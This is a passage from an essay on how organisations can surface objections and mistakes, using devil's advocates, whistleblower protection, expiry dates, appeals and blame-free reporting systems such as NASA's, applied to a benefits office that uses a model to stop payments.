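Groups often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal, whatever she thinks of it. This solves part of the volunteer's dilemma by settling who should speak, and it makes objecting less embarrassing because that is her job.

Assigning someone to play devil's advocate seems to work less well than real disagreement. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone played devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of three versions of the devil's advocate role. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may feel that they have dealt with an objection once someone has acted it out. They also have less reason to reconsider when the person objecting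 risks nothing and may not believe what she is saying.

An appointed devil's advocate can still be useful. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of experiments found that decisions were better on average with a devil's advocate than when people only received an expert's recommendation. An office with no sincere dissenter might therefore still appoint one. But a benefits office could usually find a sincere dissenter, such as a statistician at a welfare charity who already thinks the model mishandles irregular wages. The office would have to give her the data and publish its reply to her, since an objector whom the manager can ignore puts no pressure on him.

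An assigned objector can question the arrangement only if her instructions allow it. If the office asks her to check the analyst's accuracy figures, she may confirm them and never ask whether a score should stop a payment. Her independence matters too. NASA's safety offices lacked it even after the Challenger accident.

### Protected reports, expiry dates and appeals

People who see a problem may need protection more than encouragement. A 2019 EU directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have a channel for reporting certain breaches of EU law, and bans retaliation. An employer that punishes someone after they make a report has to show that it had another reason. These protections make speaking up less risky, which in the volunteer's dilemma helps more than reducing the number of people who could speak.

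Legal protection does not stop managers from trying to find out who complained. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter that criticised a recent appointment. Regulators fined him £642,430 in 2018, but he kept his job. Reporting laws mostly protect people who report illegal or dangerous conduct, so a caseworker who thinks a cut-off is lawful but cruel may get little protection, even though nobody else has the job of raising that type of objection.

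A rule normally continues until someone objects to it, but a rule with an expiry date ends unless someone renews it. If the manager's authority to use the model expired every twelve months, he would have to make the case again to keep applying it to the payments. People's tendency to leave things to others would then help end the arrangement instead of preserving it.

Legislatures have tried renewal deadlines with mixed results. In 2015, after Edward Snowden's leaks had made the US government's bulk collection of telephone records public, part of the law behind it expired. Congress replaced that part the next day with a law that ended bulk collection in that form. Britain's Coronavirus Act required the House of Commons to vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. At the first vote, in September 2020, members debated for about 90 minutes and renewed them by 330 votes to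 24. A deadline forces a new decision, but the people deciding may not look at new evidence. The office could require the manager to publish the number of wrongful stops with each renewal.

Appeals let the people affected by a rule decide whether to challenge it, and they have the strongest reason to care. Appeals work badly for people who do not know they can appeal or cannot wait for a ruling, and Green makes the same criticism of the right to human review under the GDPR. An appeal also normally settles only one case, as the tribunal rulings against Robodebt did.

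Counting successful appeals can reveal a faulty arrangement, but the count alone understates the number of mistakes. Suppose the office stops 5,000 payments in a year, 500 of them wrongly, and one in ten of those 500 claimants appeals and wins. The manager sees 50 mistakes, or 1% of stops. If staff also reviewed 200 stops chosen at random, they would find about 20 mistakes, in line with the true rate of 10%. If somebody is required to act on that finding, claimants who never appealed have a better chance of getting their money back.

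### The case against more blame

Making people answer for mistakes can lead them to protect themselves at others' expense. Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found in 1996 that when American states limited doctors' liability for malpractice, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial rise in deaths or complications. Doctors had apparently been ordering care that protected themselves more than their patients. Some later studies found smaller savings. A caseworker who fears blame for overpayments has a similar incentive to confirm every payment stop the model recommends, since nobody will criticise her for agreeing with it.

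People who fear blame also hide mistakes. In a 1996 study of hospital teams, Amy Edmondson found that nurses in better-led units reported more medication errors, apparently because they were more willing to admit them. A manager who judged the units by their reported errors would have punished the better-led ones.

Harsher penalties can therefore reduce mistakes and still leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose caseworkers wrongly stop 100 payments a month, then report and correct 60 of these mistakes, leaving 40. After their manager starts disciplining people for wrongful stops, they take more care and make only 80 mistakes a month, but they report and correct only 16, leaving 64.

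Aviation has tried to avoid this by separating reports from punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

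The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report mistakes and dangers to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator will generally not penalise someone for an accidental violation if she reported it within ten days. This exemption does not cover crimes or accidents, and repeat offenders can lose it.

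Reports can reveal faults in how work is arranged. If a hundred pilots describe the same confusing chart, that suggests the chart is at fault. It is much harder to show how many lives the reporting system has saved, because although flying has become far safer since 1976, aircraft, training and air traffic control have also improved. Reporting is also voluntary, so an increase in reports may mean that flying has become more dangerous or that people have become more honest about problems.

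Pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which cannot fine them or take away their licences. A benefits office could similarly let caseworkers report benefits they have wrongly stopped, without punishment. It would need to choose carefully who receives the reports, because caseworkers may have to report faults in a rule their manager wrote.
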